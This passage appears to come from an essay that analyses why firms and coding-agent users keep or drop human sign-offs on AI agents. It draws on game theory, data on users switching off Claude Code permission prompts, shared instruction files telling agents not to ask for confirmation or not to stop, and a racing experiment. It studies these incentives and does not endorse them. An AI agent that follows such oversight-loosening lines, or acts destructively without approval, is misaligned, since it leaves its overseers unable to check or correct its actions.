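With a bonus of 1, this is Hila's dilemma, and actors stop checking. With a bonus of 5, nobody wants to be the first to delegate, so a group that starts out checking will keep doing so. A group that starts out delegating will also stay that way, although everyone in it would be better off checking. Hila describes the second kind of game for small teams, where talking openly about standards can maintain a good norm. The same reasoning could apply to an industry where clients, auditors and partners all expect human sign-offs, and a firm without sign-offs has trouble doing business.

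Hila assumes the order of the payoffs and doesn't measure it. If careless work hurts the person who produces it enough to make the net gain negative, *T* is below *R* and there is no dilemma.

The size of the advantage also matters when firms compete repeatedly. Suppose two firms both keep their sign-offs. If one drops them, it gains $100,000 in the first quarter. Its rival then does the same, and from then on both are $20,000 a quarter worse off than if both had kept them. A firm that looks ahead more than six quarters does better to keep its sign-offs. If the first-quarter gain were $1 million, it would have to look ahead more than 12 years. A small gain is therefore easier to resist, provided that the rival would notice and respond.

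### What users have done with their permission prompts

People who use coding agents have already removed a lot of oversight. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had also created at least one standing rule allowing some shell commands to run without an approval prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

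Competition could explain this, since a developer who answers prompts all day falls behind one who doesn't. But annoyance fits better with how users approve nearly every prompt yet often reject Claude's plans. Reading a plan takes longer than clicking a button, so people who mainly wanted to keep up with competitors would presumably skip the plans too. The company Gusto adopted the automated check because "permission fatigue" was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely, and removing the irritation allowed it to keep a safeguard.

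In Sanko and Tian's October 2026 count of shared instruction files, 5.8% of distinct files had lines that loosen oversight. These lines most often add a setting that suppresses prompts (34% of such lines), tell the agent not to ask for confirmation (27%) or tell it not to stop (16%). If files with such lines gave people an edge, one would expect them to spread faster than other files, but their share was only 5.4% when Sanko and Tian counted every copy.

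People also did not loosen oversight in the files they copied. They rarely changed lines that mentioned oversight, and when they did, lines that loosened it made up 20.3% of those added and 20.2% of those removed. This gives no sign of a race to the bottom, but the test is rough because people copy a file mainly for the useful things it does, and the software that labelled the lines found only 61% of the loosening ones in a hand-labelled sample.

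But in the same study, files that install software or use administrator rights had about 1.8 times the odds of containing a line that loosens oversight, compared with files that had as much text about oversight. Stricter lines elsewhere in those files didn't offset this. Files that change shared code histories were an exception, with twice the odds of containing a line that tightens oversight. People may be more careful where their colleagues would see the damage.

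Employees may switch off oversight because it annoys them, even when the net gain is negative. An engineer who switches off the prompts is interrupted less, but the company bears nearly all of the loss if the agent deletes a database. Companies can correct this more easily than they can change what their competitors do. Claude Code lets administrators fix the permission mode for everyone, and Garner Health used this to give all 550 of its employees the automated check.

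Competition could still be a deeper cause, since an engineer may find prompts annoying because a competitor's product launch has created a deadline. Comparing employees with hobbyists, who have no rivals, would help to separate the effect of competition from simple annoyance. So would checking whether people switch off more prompts after a competitor releases something new.

### Actors who misjudge the gain

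The net-gain formula predicts behaviour only if actors estimate its terms reasonably well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points in that round. Races lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than it could earn during the race, and tied companies split the prize.

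Each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings. For a player who chose unsafe every time, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Against a rival who always plays safe, the rules imply these average results for a nine-round race in the 90% group:

| Player's choices | Average points |
|---|---|
| Safe in every round | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 99 |
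| Unsafe in every round | 12 |

In this contest *r* is extremely high, so a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. One unsafe round is therefore well worth the risk, but nine are far too risky. Even when such a small lead decides the winner, an actor does best by giving up only a little safety.

Players often chose unsafe development in all three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, although they had expected the level of risk to matter. People who were cautious in a separate test weren't significantly safer in the race either. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

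The researchers found these patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed, and they caution against reading them as causal. The players were also online volunteers with small sums at stake. But if managers react similarly, a firm may drop its sign-offs because a rival has, without working out whether it would gain anything by doing so. That mistake would be more likely if developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as those in METR's earlier study did.

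*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accuses supporters of an international AI race of a similar error. They treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best to go faster whatever the other does. The paper argues that they may overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the danger of hurrying, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. An actor that ignored these risks could expect a net gain when the true result would be a net loss.

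However, better information can also increase risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams in their model take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's skill. With two bitter rivals and skill ranging from 0 to 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither knows either team's skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have a particular reason to take risks. So it should help if a lab measures how much it loses by requiring sign-offs, but publishing who is ahead might do harm.

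### Liability, insurance and customers

Liability makes a firm count losses that would otherwise fall on others. If the payments firm had to repay its customers in full, it would lose $29,000 a month by dropping its checks instead of gaining $1,600. Liability stops working when the harm exceeds what the firm owns, because a company worth $10 million loses no more from a $1 billion disaster than from a $10 million one.

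The race experiment offers a little evidence on this, since the setback was a loss that players brought on themselves. Raising its maximum probability from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to their choices. That is discouraging, but a company facing a lawsuit has lawyers to estimate the odds and more time to consider their advice. Fernández Domingos and Han list liability among the measures that future experiments should test.

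The law can also require oversight directly, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. It describes an experiment in which an algorithm's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them. If nominal oversight satisfies the law, a firm could keep most of the gain from full delegation.

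Insurance could make managers account for rare disasters, which are easy to ignore. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing $50 million costs $50,000 a year on average, but most managers would never see it happen. If an insurer charges $50,000 more for agents that work without sign-offs, the cost appears in this year's budget. The insurer would need evidence that reviewers catch errors, such as how many planted mistakes they find. Otherwise, firms could get the lower premium by having an employee approve everything. This argument is based on incentives, and data on what insurers charge would make it much stronger.

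Customers may pay for oversight too. A firm that produces 5% less than its rival earns the same revenue if its customers pay 5.3% more. Han and colleagues criticise race models for leaving users out, since the pace of AI progress depends partly on whether people trust AI in areas such as finance and health care. If some customers care a lot about errors and others care mainly about price, firms that keep oversight could survive alongside firms that drop it, much as in Hila's stratified assurance.

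Claude Code customers' choices so far provide mixed evidence. Anthropic made the automated check the default for individuals and smaller teams, but left it opt-in for large organisations for the time being so that their administrators could review the change first. Gusto and Garner Health wanted a safeguard but were satisfied with an automatic one.

Customers can reward careful firms only if they can tell which firms are careful. Hila warns that errors spread unnoticed when careful and careless work look the same. A client who is offered two equally polished reports and cannot tell which one an accountant has checked will probably buy the cheaper one.
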